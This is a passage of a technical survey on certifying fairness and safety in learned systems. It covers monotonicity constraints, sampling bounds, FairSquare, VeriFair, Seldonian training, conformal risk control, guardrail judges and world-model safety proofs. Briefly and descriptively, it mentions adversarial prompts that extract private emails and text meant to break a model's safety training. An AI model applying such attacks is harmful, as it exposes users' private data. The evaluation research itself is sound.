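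They tried it on a network that rates job candidates on four scores given by psychologists. The network was tiny, with five units in each of its two hidden layers, and the algorithm certified it after 423 steps. Their formula for the maximum number of steps gives about 34,000 for this network, but more than 4 trillion for ten inputs with the same constants. The method also requires the score to rise everywhere. Where the score is level, s is 0 and a test covers nothing, so the algorithm cannot certify a network whose score stops rising after 20 years of experience, even though more experience never lowers the score.

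### What the constraint costs in accuracy

Networks designed to guarantee monotonicity now do at least as well as networks trained freely and then certified. On COMPAS, the certified networks of Liu and colleagues reached 68.8 per cent accuracy. The design by Sartor and colleagues reached 69.5 per cent, and a newer one in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) reached 69.6 per cent. Krasnov and colleagues also proved that when a network groups cases by their features, a monotone network can reproduce the grouping with at most twice as many features.

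These benchmarks compare monotone models with one another, so they do not show how much performance a model loses by being monotone. Koklev (2025) measured this loss in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* by training credit models with and without monotonicity constraints on the same data. The models were gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, built with three popular libraries that can enforce monotonicity. The table gives average losses across the three libraries. AUC is the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, and the Brier score measures the error in predicted probabilities.

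| Dataset | Cases | Constrained inputs | Loss in AUC | Increase in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 30,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish companies | 10,503 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German credit | 1,000 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

On the two largest datasets, the constraints barely reduced performance. Koklev suggests that they reduce it more when there are many of them relative to the amount of data, as with the Polish companies, though five datasets are too few to confirm this. Wang and Gupta used the same Taiwanese data to ensure that a model never penalised people for paying bills early, and accuracy fell from 82.02 to 80.86 per cent with six constraints. They attributed the fall to chance, but part of it may have been real, because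 Koklev found a small, statistically detectable loss in AUC on these data with all three libraries.

Choosing the wrong direction lowers AUC much more. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints, AUC fell by 2.5 to 21.2 per cent. For the Polish companies, reversing them increased the loss in AUC only 1.6-fold, which suggests that the supposedly correct directions did not fit those data well either.

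A constraint can be worth keeping even when it lowers measured accuracy. Wang and Gupta describe a model that learns to score résumés from past ratings by people who discriminated against older candidates. The model may then give candidates lower scores for long experience. A constraint prevents this but lowers measured accuracy, because the test ratings contain the same discrimination.

### Monotonicity and group averages

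A model can favor poorer applicants in every individual comparison and still give them a lower average score. Suppose a scholarship model uses only grades and family poverty:

| Grades | Score if richer | Score if poorer | Share of richer applicants | Share of poorer applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 | 0.9 | 80% | 20% |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.3 | 20% | 80% |

A poorer applicant scores 0.1 higher than a richer one with the same grades. But richer applicants average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, while poorer applicants average 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens because far more of the richer applicants have high grades.

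Monotonicity does limit the gap. Let C be the largest ratio, over all levels of the other inputs, between the share of richer applicants at that level and the share of poorer applicants there. Wang and Gupta prove, in their Lemma 1, that if no score is negative, then

average score of richer applicants ≤ C × average score of poorer applicants.

The proof takes two steps. The first gives every richer applicant the score that a poorer applicant with the same grades would get. By monotonicity, this cannot lower the average, and in the example it rises from 0.68 to 0.78. The second step replaces the richer group's shares with the poorer group's. Each old share is at most C times the new one, so the old average is at most C times the new average.

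In the example, C is 80/20 = 4, so the bound is 4 × 0.42 = 1.68, which is useless because no score exceeds 0.9. If 60 per cent of richer and 50 per cent of poorer applicants had high grades, C would be 1.2, and the richer group's average could be at most 20 per cent higher. The bound therefore helps only when the groups are already similar. With many inputs, some combination may occur in one group and never in the other, in which case there may be no finite C. Calculating C also requires data about the population, which certifying monotonicity does not.

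Equal averages do not ensure monotonicity either. Wang and Gupta imagine a sports team that accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. If men and women had the same height distribution, the team would accept both at the same rate, yet at every height it would accept one sex and reject the other.

In practice, the constraint can still narrow gaps between groups. Wang and Gupta trained models to rank 619,327 school projects for donors, with constraints that favored poorer schools and projects reaching more students. AUC stayed at 0.746. The largest gap in selection rates favoring a richer group over a poorer one fell from 0.75 to 0.26 percentage points, though it was small to begin with.

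### When other inputs do not stay fixed

The main limit of monotonicity is the condition that all other inputs stay the same, because in real life they often change together. Suppose a lender's model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, with the formula

score = income + 2 × ratio.

The score rises with income if the debt-to-income ratio stays fixed, so a proof that the model is monotone in income would be correct. But when someone with a debt of 0.3 raises their income from 0.5 to 0.6, their ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and their score falls from 1.7 to 1.6.

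Wang and Gupta answer that "all relevant features must be identified and constrained". If the lender also requires that a higher ratio never raise the score, that rules out this formula. More generally, when every input that changes has a constraint and moves in the favorable direction, the score cannot fall, because the changes can be made one at a time and none of them lowers it. The designers still have to find all the relevant inputs. A hiring model may be monotone in years of experience but give lower scores to people who graduated long ago, which brings back the age discrimination that the constraint was meant to prevent.

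Even a complete set of monotonicity constraints does not settle trade-offs between inputs. If a student raises her grades by taking easier courses, one input improves and another gets worse, and the constraints do not determine whether her score should rise. Proponents can reply that the duty not to penalize good grades doesn't determine this either, since it forbids counting the grades themselves against her but leaves the school free to consider how hard her courses were. Wang and Gupta compare their constraints to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them.

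Some inputs have no better or worse direction. Wang and Gupta note that their method does not directly apply to addresses, photographs or voice recordings. A hiring system that scores video interviews could be monotone in years of experience, but monotonicity would not constrain how a candidate's face or accent affects the score.

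## The case for statistical guarantees

Monotonicity and non-use compare one input with another, but many complaints about learned systems concern rates in a population. For example, a face-recognition system may fail more often for one ethnic group, or a bank may approve a smaller share of women than of men. A single decision cannot prove or disprove such a complaint. Advocates of statistical guarantees hold that these rates matter most, and that the way to measure them is to draw a random sample.

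Sampling is also practical because a tester can run the system without seeing its parameters, and a network with a billion parameters requires no more test cases than one with ten. Sampling can also distinguish between systems that all fail a proof. Kim and colleagues found violations of non-use in all 32 networks they checked, so for such networks it may be more useful to estimate how many applicants the violations affect.

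### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tester draws n applicants at random, looks for some failure in each case, and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls below 5 per cent when

p > 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

If a sample of 3,000 cases contains no failures, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent. This means that if the rate were higher, fewer than 5 in 100 samples of this size would contain no failures. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of being acceptable. A failure rate of 0.1 per cent among a million applicants would still affect 1,000 people, which is why advocates of proof want a stronger guarantee.

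When the sample does contain failures, testers commonly use an interval that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Its upper limit is the rate at which a result this good or better would have only a 2.5 per cent chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which a result this bad or worse would have only a 2.5 per cent chance. The method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, so its confidence level holds even for small samples and rare failures. A tester who needs only an upper limit can put the whole 5 per cent on that side. For 3,000 cases:

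| Failures | Observed rate | One-sided upper limit | Two-sided interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.10% | 0% to 0.12% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.001% to 0.19% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 0.26% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 5 | 0.17% | 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.39% |

A system that fails three times in 3,000 tests has an observed failure rate of 0.1 per cent, but the tester can certify only that its true rate is at most 0.26 per cent.

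Group fairness requires a bound on the gap between two rates. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one. For n independent yes-or-no outcomes, the chance that the sample rate is off by t or more is at most 2exp(−2nt²), whatever the true rate. To know the gap in approval rates between men and women within 5 percentage points, it is enough to know each rate within 2.5 points. Allowing a 2.5 per cent chance of error for each group keeps the total chance at or below 5 per cent:

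2exp(−2n × 0.025²) = 0.025, so n = ln 80 / (2 × 0.025²) ≈ 3,500 people per group.

Applying the inequality directly to the difference gives a bound of 2exp(−nt²), which requires a smaller sample of about 1,480 people per group. In both versions, halving the margin to 2.5 points quadruples the required sample. Raising the confidence takes far fewer additional people, since the same fourfold increase at the original margin would raise it from 95 to about 99.9999 per cent.

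These figures assume that the tester draws people independently from the relevant population and fixes the sample size in advance. A bound on the gap between men and women does not cover smaller groups such as older women or women from one region, each of which needs a large enough sample of its own.

### Proof relative to a population model

A dataset may not represent the people a system will be used on, so *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) replaces it with a population model, a small program that generates random people and their features. The paper describes a scenario in which a government agency builds such a model from census data and publishes it, so that every organisation has to measure its software's fairness against the same model.

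Given a population model, group fairness becomes a mathematical statement that a program can prove. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents FairSquare, a tool for doing this. In the paper's example, an employer hires anyone who attended a top-five college, as well as anyone whose years of experience minus their college's rank is greater than −5. The rule does not use ethnicity, but in the population model minority applicants attend colleges that rank five places lower on average. To meet the fairness requirement, the employer must hire minority applicants at more than 90 per cent of the rate for everyone else.

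FairSquare translates the population model and the hiring rule into a single formula that describes a region in the space of possible applicants, such as minority applicants who get the job. The probability of drawing someone from that region is its volume, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is. Such regions have awkward shapes, so the tool packs them with boxes, whose weighted volumes are easy to calculate. Each new box raises a lower bound on the probability, and boxes packed into the rest of the space lower the upper bound. The tool stops when the bounds are tight enough to show whether the ratio of hiring rates is above or below 0.9. It proved the original rule unfair, then proved the rule fair after the researchers changed it to count each year of experience five times.

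The evaluation of FairSquare covered 13 small classifiers that predicted whether someone earned a high salary, each paired with three population models. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 combinations within its time limits, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair. None of the decision trees used sex, so all of them satisfied non-use, yet several were unfair to women because they used features correlated with sex. The verdict also depended on the population model. One tree was fair when all features were independent of sex, but unfair in both models that included correlations. Each proof is exact for its population model but does not show that the model resembles the real population.

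FairSquare's exact calculations are slow, and the neural networks in its tests had at most two hidden units. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, instead sample people from the population model, run the classifier on them and count the outcomes. Their tool, VeriFair, keeps sampling until it has enough evidence for a verdict. The ordinary Hoeffding bound is unsafe for this because each check of the data adds another chance of a wrong verdict, so VeriFair uses a wider version that holds at every sample size at once. VeriFair settled all 39 of FairSquare's problems in under 200 seconds each, while FairSquare left four unsolved after 900 seconds on the same machine.

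The researchers also tested a network with about 16 million parameters that recognises sketches of dogs. To count as fair, it had to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85 per cent as often as dogs drawn by Americans. The true ratio was about 59 per cent, and VeriFair found the network unfair after 28,000 samples and about ten minutes, with at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of error. Allowing a 1 in 100,000 chance of error reduced the number of samples to 14,000. The tool took much longer when the requirement was close to the true ratio. At 60 per cent it took 84 hours, and at 59 per cent it had not reached a verdict after 96 hours.

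The figure of 1 in 10 billion accounts only for errors caused by unlucky sampling. The population model in this test was a neural network that had learned to produce sketches, and the guarantee does not cover any difference between the dogs it drew and the dogs people draw. Bastani and colleagues suggest that VeriFair could instead sample real people as they arrive, though an unfair system might operate for some time before the tool detected the problem.

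VeriFair can also check consistency statistically, by testing whether the scores of randomly chosen pairs differ by no more than the pairs' features allow. This check is weaker than it may appear because most random pairs are dissimilar and pass easily, so the test may include hardly any of the similar pairs that consistency is meant to protect. Albarghouthi and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the pass rate over similar pairs only.

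### Training with a built-in test

Testing a finished model leaves open what to do when it fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, make the test part of training. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user supplies a measure g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably, and a tolerance δ, such as 5 per cent. An algorithm a that trains on random data D must then satisfy

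Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a candidate model that is accurate and looks likely to pass the test, and the other to calculate a high-confidence upper limit on g for that candidate. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the model, and otherwise it returns "no solution found". The algorithm uses separate data for the test because training searches for a model that looks good on the data it sees, so testing on the same data would make the model look better than it is.

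Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. Seldonian algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with approximately 95 per cent probability. The probability is approximate because these algorithms assume that averages follow a bell curve. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) calls such algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" and explains that algorithms without these assumptions tend to need too much data to be practical.

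The same scheme can limit harm. In simulations of people with type 1 diabetes, an algorithm using it adjusted the rule for how much insulin to inject before meals. Across 200 trials, it never returned a rule that made low blood sugar more common, whereas a standard algorithm whose objective penalised low blood sugar often did. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the scheme to language models, using the held-back data to bound a measure of unsafe behaviour.

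The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, and a run that returns nothing counts as a success. If no acceptable model exists for a problem, the algorithm could keep the guarantee by returning nothing 95 per cent of the time, but every model it did return would be unacceptable. A company that repeated the procedure 14 times on fresh data would have about an even chance of getting at least one unacceptable model. Thomas and colleagues also state that their framework cannot prevent undesirable behaviour that the user never considered.

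### Setting a cutoff with conformal risk control

Conformal risk control adjusts a setting, such as the loan model's cutoff, without changing the model itself. Suppose a bank wants at most 3 per cent of all applicants to receive a loan and then default. It has records of 999 people and knows whether each would have repaid. A person's loss at a given cutoff is 1 if the model approves them and they default, and 0 otherwise. Raising the cutoff never increases this loss.

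The general rule, as *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives it, is to choose the smallest setting λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) × average loss at λ + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of past cases, B the largest possible loss and α the limit. Here n = 999, B = 1 and α = 0.03, so the bank picks the lowest cutoff at which at most 29 of the 999 people would have received a loan and defaulted.

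The guarantee depends on the extra term B/(n + 1). If the bank already knew the next applicant's outcome, it could choose the lowest cutoff that kept the average loss of all 1,000 people within 3 per cent. The next applicant is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so their expected loss would also be at most 3 per cent. Because the bank doesn't know the outcome, it assumes the largest possible loss, which the extra term accounts for. This assumption can't lower the cutoff, and raising the cutoff doesn't increase the loss.

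The argument holds regardless of the model's accuracy, provided that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. Real lending data often violate this assumption. A bank observes repayment only for people it lent to, and they may differ from those it refused.

The loss must also be monotone, meaning that it never rises as the setting becomes stricter. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. The bounded-harm rule for the loan model can violate the condition. It limits defaults to 5 in 100 of the people the model approves, and raising the cutoff can increase that share if the people newly excluded would have repaid. One remedy replaces each loss with the largest loss at that setting or any stricter one, but this gives useful results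 only when the original loss is nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if adding one case to the data would hardly affect the result. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) extends the method to systems that choose actions, where the expected loss may also rise and fall.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the guarantee is an average over the past data and the next case. An unlucky set of 999 records can therefore produce a cutoff with a default rate above 3 per cent, and the theorem doesn't limit how often this happens. The average also covers all applicants together, so an overall rate of 3 per cent could be 1 per cent among one half of them and 5 per cent among the other.

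### Sampling language models

A language model accepts almost any text and usually generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it calculates, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) argue that statistical certification is the strongest kind available for language models, because existing verifiers cannot handle them and companies often keep the models' parameters secret.

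The tester must first specify a probability distribution over prompts, which can be done in the programming language Lumos. A Lumos program describes a graph of related items, samples random pieces of it and turns them into prompts. To test conversations, for example, each point in the graph can be a question that invites a harmful answer, with lines joining questions of similar meaning. A random path through the graph then gives a coherent conversation. The tester runs the model on many independent prompts, counts the acceptable responses and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of an acceptable response.

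Such certificates can establish that a system is bad. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, had at most a 10 per cent chance of giving a safe response in driving scenarios with a right turn in the rain. The 4-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen-3 had at least a 24 per cent chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts. Both figures depend on the chosen distribution, so the second does not measure how often the model would reveal an email address to ordinary users, who write different prompts.

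Lumos can also express a certificate for counterfactual bias, which Chaudhary and others introduced in 2024. The certificate uses sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. The tester begins every prompt in a set with the same random text, which can include text meant to break down the model's safety training. A judge then decides whether the responses show bias. The result is an interval for the probability that a set of responses is unbiased.

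A difference between two responses is harder to interpret than one in the loan model, where changing the attribute a changes nothing else. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that comparing such prompts assumes the attribute caused any difference, and proposes paraphrases as a baseline. If changing "he" to "she" altered 8 per cent of a model's answers, and harmless rewording altered 7 per cent, most of the apparent bias would be the model's general sensitivity to wording. Some differences are also correct, as when the advice concerns a drug that is dangerous in pregnancy. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore labels about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic information should affect the answer. Those labels are ethical and factual judgements, and a confidence interval does not account for mistakes in them.

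### Bounds on the probability of a harmful answer

Even for one fixed prompt, a well-trained model may give a harmful answer so rarely that a sample contains none. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful answer then starts at zero, which leaves open whether the model can give one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on this probability that is above zero and holds with certainty, without a confidence level.

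The possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The model assigns a probability to each branch, and multiplying these along a path gives the exact probability of that partial answer. A detector checks each partial answer. When it flags one as harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too, so the search adds that partial answer's probability to a running total. The true probability of harm is at least this total, because unexplored branches can only add to it. The search favours branches where the model's internal activity resembles its activity on known harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the search finds less harm, but the bound is still correct.

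In one experiment with Llama 3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers and gave an interval of 0 to 4.9 per cent for the probability of one. With the same budget, the tree search proved that this probability was at least 6 in 10 million. For Phi-4, 1,000 tokens were enough to sample only about a dozen answers, so the interval ran from 0 to about 26 per cent. The lower bounds proved by the tree search for Phi-4 were at most 3 in 100 trillion.

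A lower bound on harm can refute the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer to a prompt, but it cannot show that the model is safe. That requires an upper bound, which takes many samples when failures are very rare. An upper bound of 1 in a million, for example, takes about 3 million sampled answers, none of them harmful. Each bound also holds only for one prompt and one way of choosing tokens. In most of the experiments, the detector classified an answer as harmful based only on whether it contained a word from a list.

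### Judges that make mistakes

Somebody has to decide whether each sampled answer is acceptable. People are slow and expensive, so testers increasingly use another language model as the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for its errors. Let t be the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and f the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. If the system's true failure rate is p, the judge flags a share

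f + (t − f)p

of all answers. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a system that fails 5 per cent of the time gets a flag on 14 per cent of its answers. A judge that misses half the failures and never raises a false alarm would flag only 2.5 per cent, and a tester who trusted it would badly underestimate the failure rate.

The tester estimates t and f from answers that people have also labelled, so the estimates are uncertain too. Feng and colleagues lower the pass mark to allow for this. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent, the judge labels 10,000 answers, and people label 1,000, of which 50 are bad. Their formula then lowers the pass mark from 14 per cent of answers flagged to 12.3 per cent, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 2.9 per cent. With only 100 human labels, 5 of them bad, the pass mark falls to 9 per cent. Even a perfect system would usually fail that test, because the judge wrongly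 flags about 10 per cent of good answers.

In this example the judge makes certification harder. Using the 1,000 human labels alone, a tester could certify a system with an observed failure rate of up to 3.9 per cent. Feng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which adding a judge helps. To meet it for a system that fails 2.5 per cent of the time, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 to about 1 per cent. Their experiments with toxic comments and chatbot answers agreed with the theory, as only good judges greatly increased the chance of certifying an acceptable system.

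The procedure is designed to certify an unacceptable system at most 5 per cent of the time. That figure is approximate because the theorem adds an error term, which shrinks as the samples grow. The approximation is worst when people have labelled very few bad answers. Any bias in the human labels also biases the certificate. Feng and colleagues warn against confusing statistical validity with moral correctness.

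Testers can also certify the judge itself. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, do so without holding back any data for testing. Error on the training data is normally too optimistic, because training selects a judge that fits those examples. PAC-Bayes bounds, which Bastian and colleagues use for group fairness, correct for this by adding a penalty for complexity. A simpler bound shows the idea. If b bits are enough to describe what the judge learned, training chose among at most 2ᵇ possible judges. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

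true error ≤ training error + √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

At 95 per cent confidence, the penalty for 80 bits is 19 percentage points with 792 examples and 1 point with 300,567. For 800,000 bits, it is 96 points even with the larger sample, which makes the bound useless.

Lamb and colleagues therefore started from existing guardrail models, which screen the prompts and outputs of other models, and let training change them very little. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they could describe the changes in as few as 80 bits. They used a tighter formula than the one above and tested five guardrail models on four datasets of 792 to 300,567 examples. On the largest dataset, the certified error rates were between 16.9 and 22.6 per cent. Standard fine-tuning produced slightly more accurate guardrail models, but describing its changes took at least 800,000 bits, and its certificates allowed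 an error rate of 100 per cent.

A certified error of about 20 per cent is informative, but it may be too high for a judge that decides which answers to block. It also combines missed harms with false alarms, so a judge that approved everything would have a 20 per cent error rate if a fifth of all answers were harmful. The method of Feng and colleagues requires a separate rate for each kind of error. The certificate also applies only to one fixed generator's answers to one distribution of prompts, so a new system prompt requires a new certificate.

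### Contradictions as evidence

Some faults can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a language model puts the probability that a borrower will default at 70 per cent and, when asked separately, puts the probability that the same borrower will not default at 50 per cent. The two should add up to 100 per cent but add up to 120, so at least one is off by 10 points or more, whatever the true probability is.

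The same reasoning applies to ethical questions on which people disagree. A tester can ask which of two applicants deserves a scholarship more, then ask again with the names in the opposite order. If the model picks whichever name comes first, its two answers contradict each other, and at least one is wrong. The model also contradicts itself if it ranks Ana above Ben, Ben above Carla and Carla above Ana. Testing this kind of logical consistency requires no measure of similarity between people, whereas testing whether similar people receive similar scores does.

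One contradictory pair of answers proves a fault, and a random sample of pairs shows how common the fault is. If 4 per cent of pairs contain a contradiction, at least 2 per cent of all the answers are wrong, because at least one of the two answers in each such pair is wrong. A tester can use a Clopper–Pearson interval to turn the observed share into a guaranteed minimum error rate. If the model picks its words at random, a contradiction still shows that at least one of the two answers was wrong, but the model might usually answer both questions consistently.

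Passing such tests is weak evidence that a model is right. A model that always preferred the richer applicant would never contradict itself. A model that gave every event a probability of 50 per cent would pass the test that the probabilities of default and repayment add up to 100 per cent. It would fail a test with three outcomes, such as early repayment, late repayment and default, because its probabilities would add up to 150 per cent.

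## The case for proving bounds on harm against a model of the world

A tester can sample a chatbot's answers and bound how often they look harmful. But the harm happens later, when somebody acts on an answer, and depends on that person's circumstances as well as on the text. Sampling real harm is also often unacceptable, as it would be to let a new power-grid controller cause blackouts in order to measure how often it does. Some researchers therefore want to model a system's surroundings mathematically and prove a bound on harm within that model.

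In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach by comparing AI with bridge-building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. They also note that test results can go out of date. A self-driving car may complete a million test miles safely, but if human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, that record no longer shows how safe the car is.

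### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to determine the effects of the system's actions.

For example, a learned network might steer a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse where people work. Each delivery takes 100 steps. The world model gives the probabilities of where the robot and the workers will be after the next step. The specification limits the chance of a collision during a delivery to 0.001, and the verifier tries to prove that the robot stays within this limit.

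If π is the rule by which the system chooses its actions and m is the world model, the specification is a function ψ(π, m) with values between 0 and 1, in this case the probability of a collision. The verifier calculates this number or a range that contains it. The world model may give a set of probability distributions for the next step instead of a single one, for example when its designers don't know how likely a worker is to turn left. The verifier must then allow for every distribution in the set.

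The proposal allows guarantees of very different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system never violates the specification in the world model. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit that would become correct if the computer could run forever, and such an estimate may still be badly wrong when somebody has to rely on it. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank versions of each component by how much safety they would provide:

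| Component | A weak version | A stronger version | The strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Causal models that experts have fully audited | No model: the specification holds in all possible worlds |
| Specification | Ordinary language that an AI system interprets | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | A complete formula for everything people want |
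| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proved limit on the probability of failure | The same, with a proof that people can read and check |

A strong verifier cannot make up for an inaccurate world model, because even a flawless proof establishes only what is true in the model.

### What counts as harm

Collisions are easy to define, but harm in general is not. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure it by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened if the system had taken some default action. Let U be how good an outcome is for that person. The harm an action caused is the expected value of

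max{0, U(outcome of the default action) − U(actual outcome)},

given what is known about the actual case.

Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Under both treatments, 80 per cent of patients survive. If no treatment is the default, and treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered anyway and patients who would not, the two differ in harm:

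| Patients who | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30% | 40% |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0% | 10% |
| Difference (gain in survival) | 30% | 30% |

Richens and colleagues let a decision-maker apply an extra penalty for harm, and any such penalty makes treatment 1 the better choice. But survival rates alone cannot establish the 10 per cent figure for harm. Treatment 2's harm could range from zero, if it killed only patients who would have died anyway, to 20 per cent, if it killed only patients who would have recovered without it. Measuring harm therefore requires a causal model, even when the data on outcomes are perfect.

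*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm using a default utility instead of a default action. Under this definition, an action harms someone if the outcome is worse than the default utility, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Beckers and colleagues use a notion of cause that covers cases in which simply comparing the outcomes with and without an action fails to identify harm. Suppose a military drone bombs a refugee camp that rebels were about to destroy. The refugees would have died even if the drone had not fired, so the comparison shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees. The refugees would then have lived if the drone had not fired, so the attack caused their deaths. A more general version of Richens and colleagues' definition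 can give the same answer.

The two definitions give different results for a doctor who follows clinical guidelines. The doctor prescribes the recommended drug for a mild illness, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction. Suppose the patient's utility is 0.7 with the untreated illness and 0.2 after the reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm is max{0, 0.2 − 0.2} = 0, because the doctor took that action. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility of 0.7 and conclude that the doctor harmed the patient, because the outcome was below 0.7 and not prescribing would have led to a better one.

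Choosing "no treatment" as the default action would remove the disagreement, since the harm would then be 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. But a certificate depends heavily on the default. If the default is to follow the guidelines, a medical system that always follows them has a harm of zero, however many patients have allergic reactions. A hospital might reasonably use that default to decide whether the system acted properly, but could not use it to estimate how many patients the system will injure.

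The result can also depend on which alternatives the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, because doing nothing would have led to a worse crash. By their definition the car harmed Bob, but it did not "strictly" harm him, because the only alternative in the model was worse. Bob argues that the car should have alerted him, since he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

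### A bound that allows for many world models

Any single world model may be wrong, so Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider many candidate models, called theories. Each theory starts with a prior weight, which rises or falls according to how well the theory predicts the data. They aim to find an upper limit on the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory that is.

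Averaging the theories' predictions isn't safe, because the true theory may be outvoted by theories that predict less harm. Bengio and colleagues look instead for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has the largest weight. Now choose the theory with the largest value of

weight × predicted probability of harm.

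This product is at least as large for the chosen theory as for the true one, and the chosen theory's weight is no larger than the true theory's. The chosen theory's predicted probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true probability. The theorem guarantees this once there is enough data, but it does not establish how much is enough.

An acting system's data are not independent, because its actions affect what it observes. For this case, Bengio and colleagues use the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. They rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory always stays on the list with probability at least 1 − δ. As long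 as it does, the highest probability of harm that any theory on the list predicts is an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

For example, suppose there are 100 theories with equal prior weights of 0.01, and δ is 0.05. Then α must be below 0.0005, so take 0.0004. After some data, three theories hold practically all the weight:

| Theory | Weight | Predicted probability of harm | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
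| A | 90% | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 9.97% | 2% | Yes |
| C | 0.03% | 90% | No |

The weighted average is about 0.3 per cent, but the upper limit is 2 per cent, which comes from theory B. If theory C had slightly more weight, the limit would jump to 90 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues tested such limits in a simulated game. A player repeatedly chooses among ten actions with unknown average rewards, and any reward above a threshold causes an explosion that ends the game. A guardrail blocks actions whose estimated risk is too high. When α was close to zero, the guardrail prevented most explosions but blocked almost every action, so the player earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. The game had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee would require α to be below 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail is overcautious.

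The risk allowed for each action also accumulates. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities often failed when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per action, because 25 actions at that risk would cause an explosion 93 per cent of the time.

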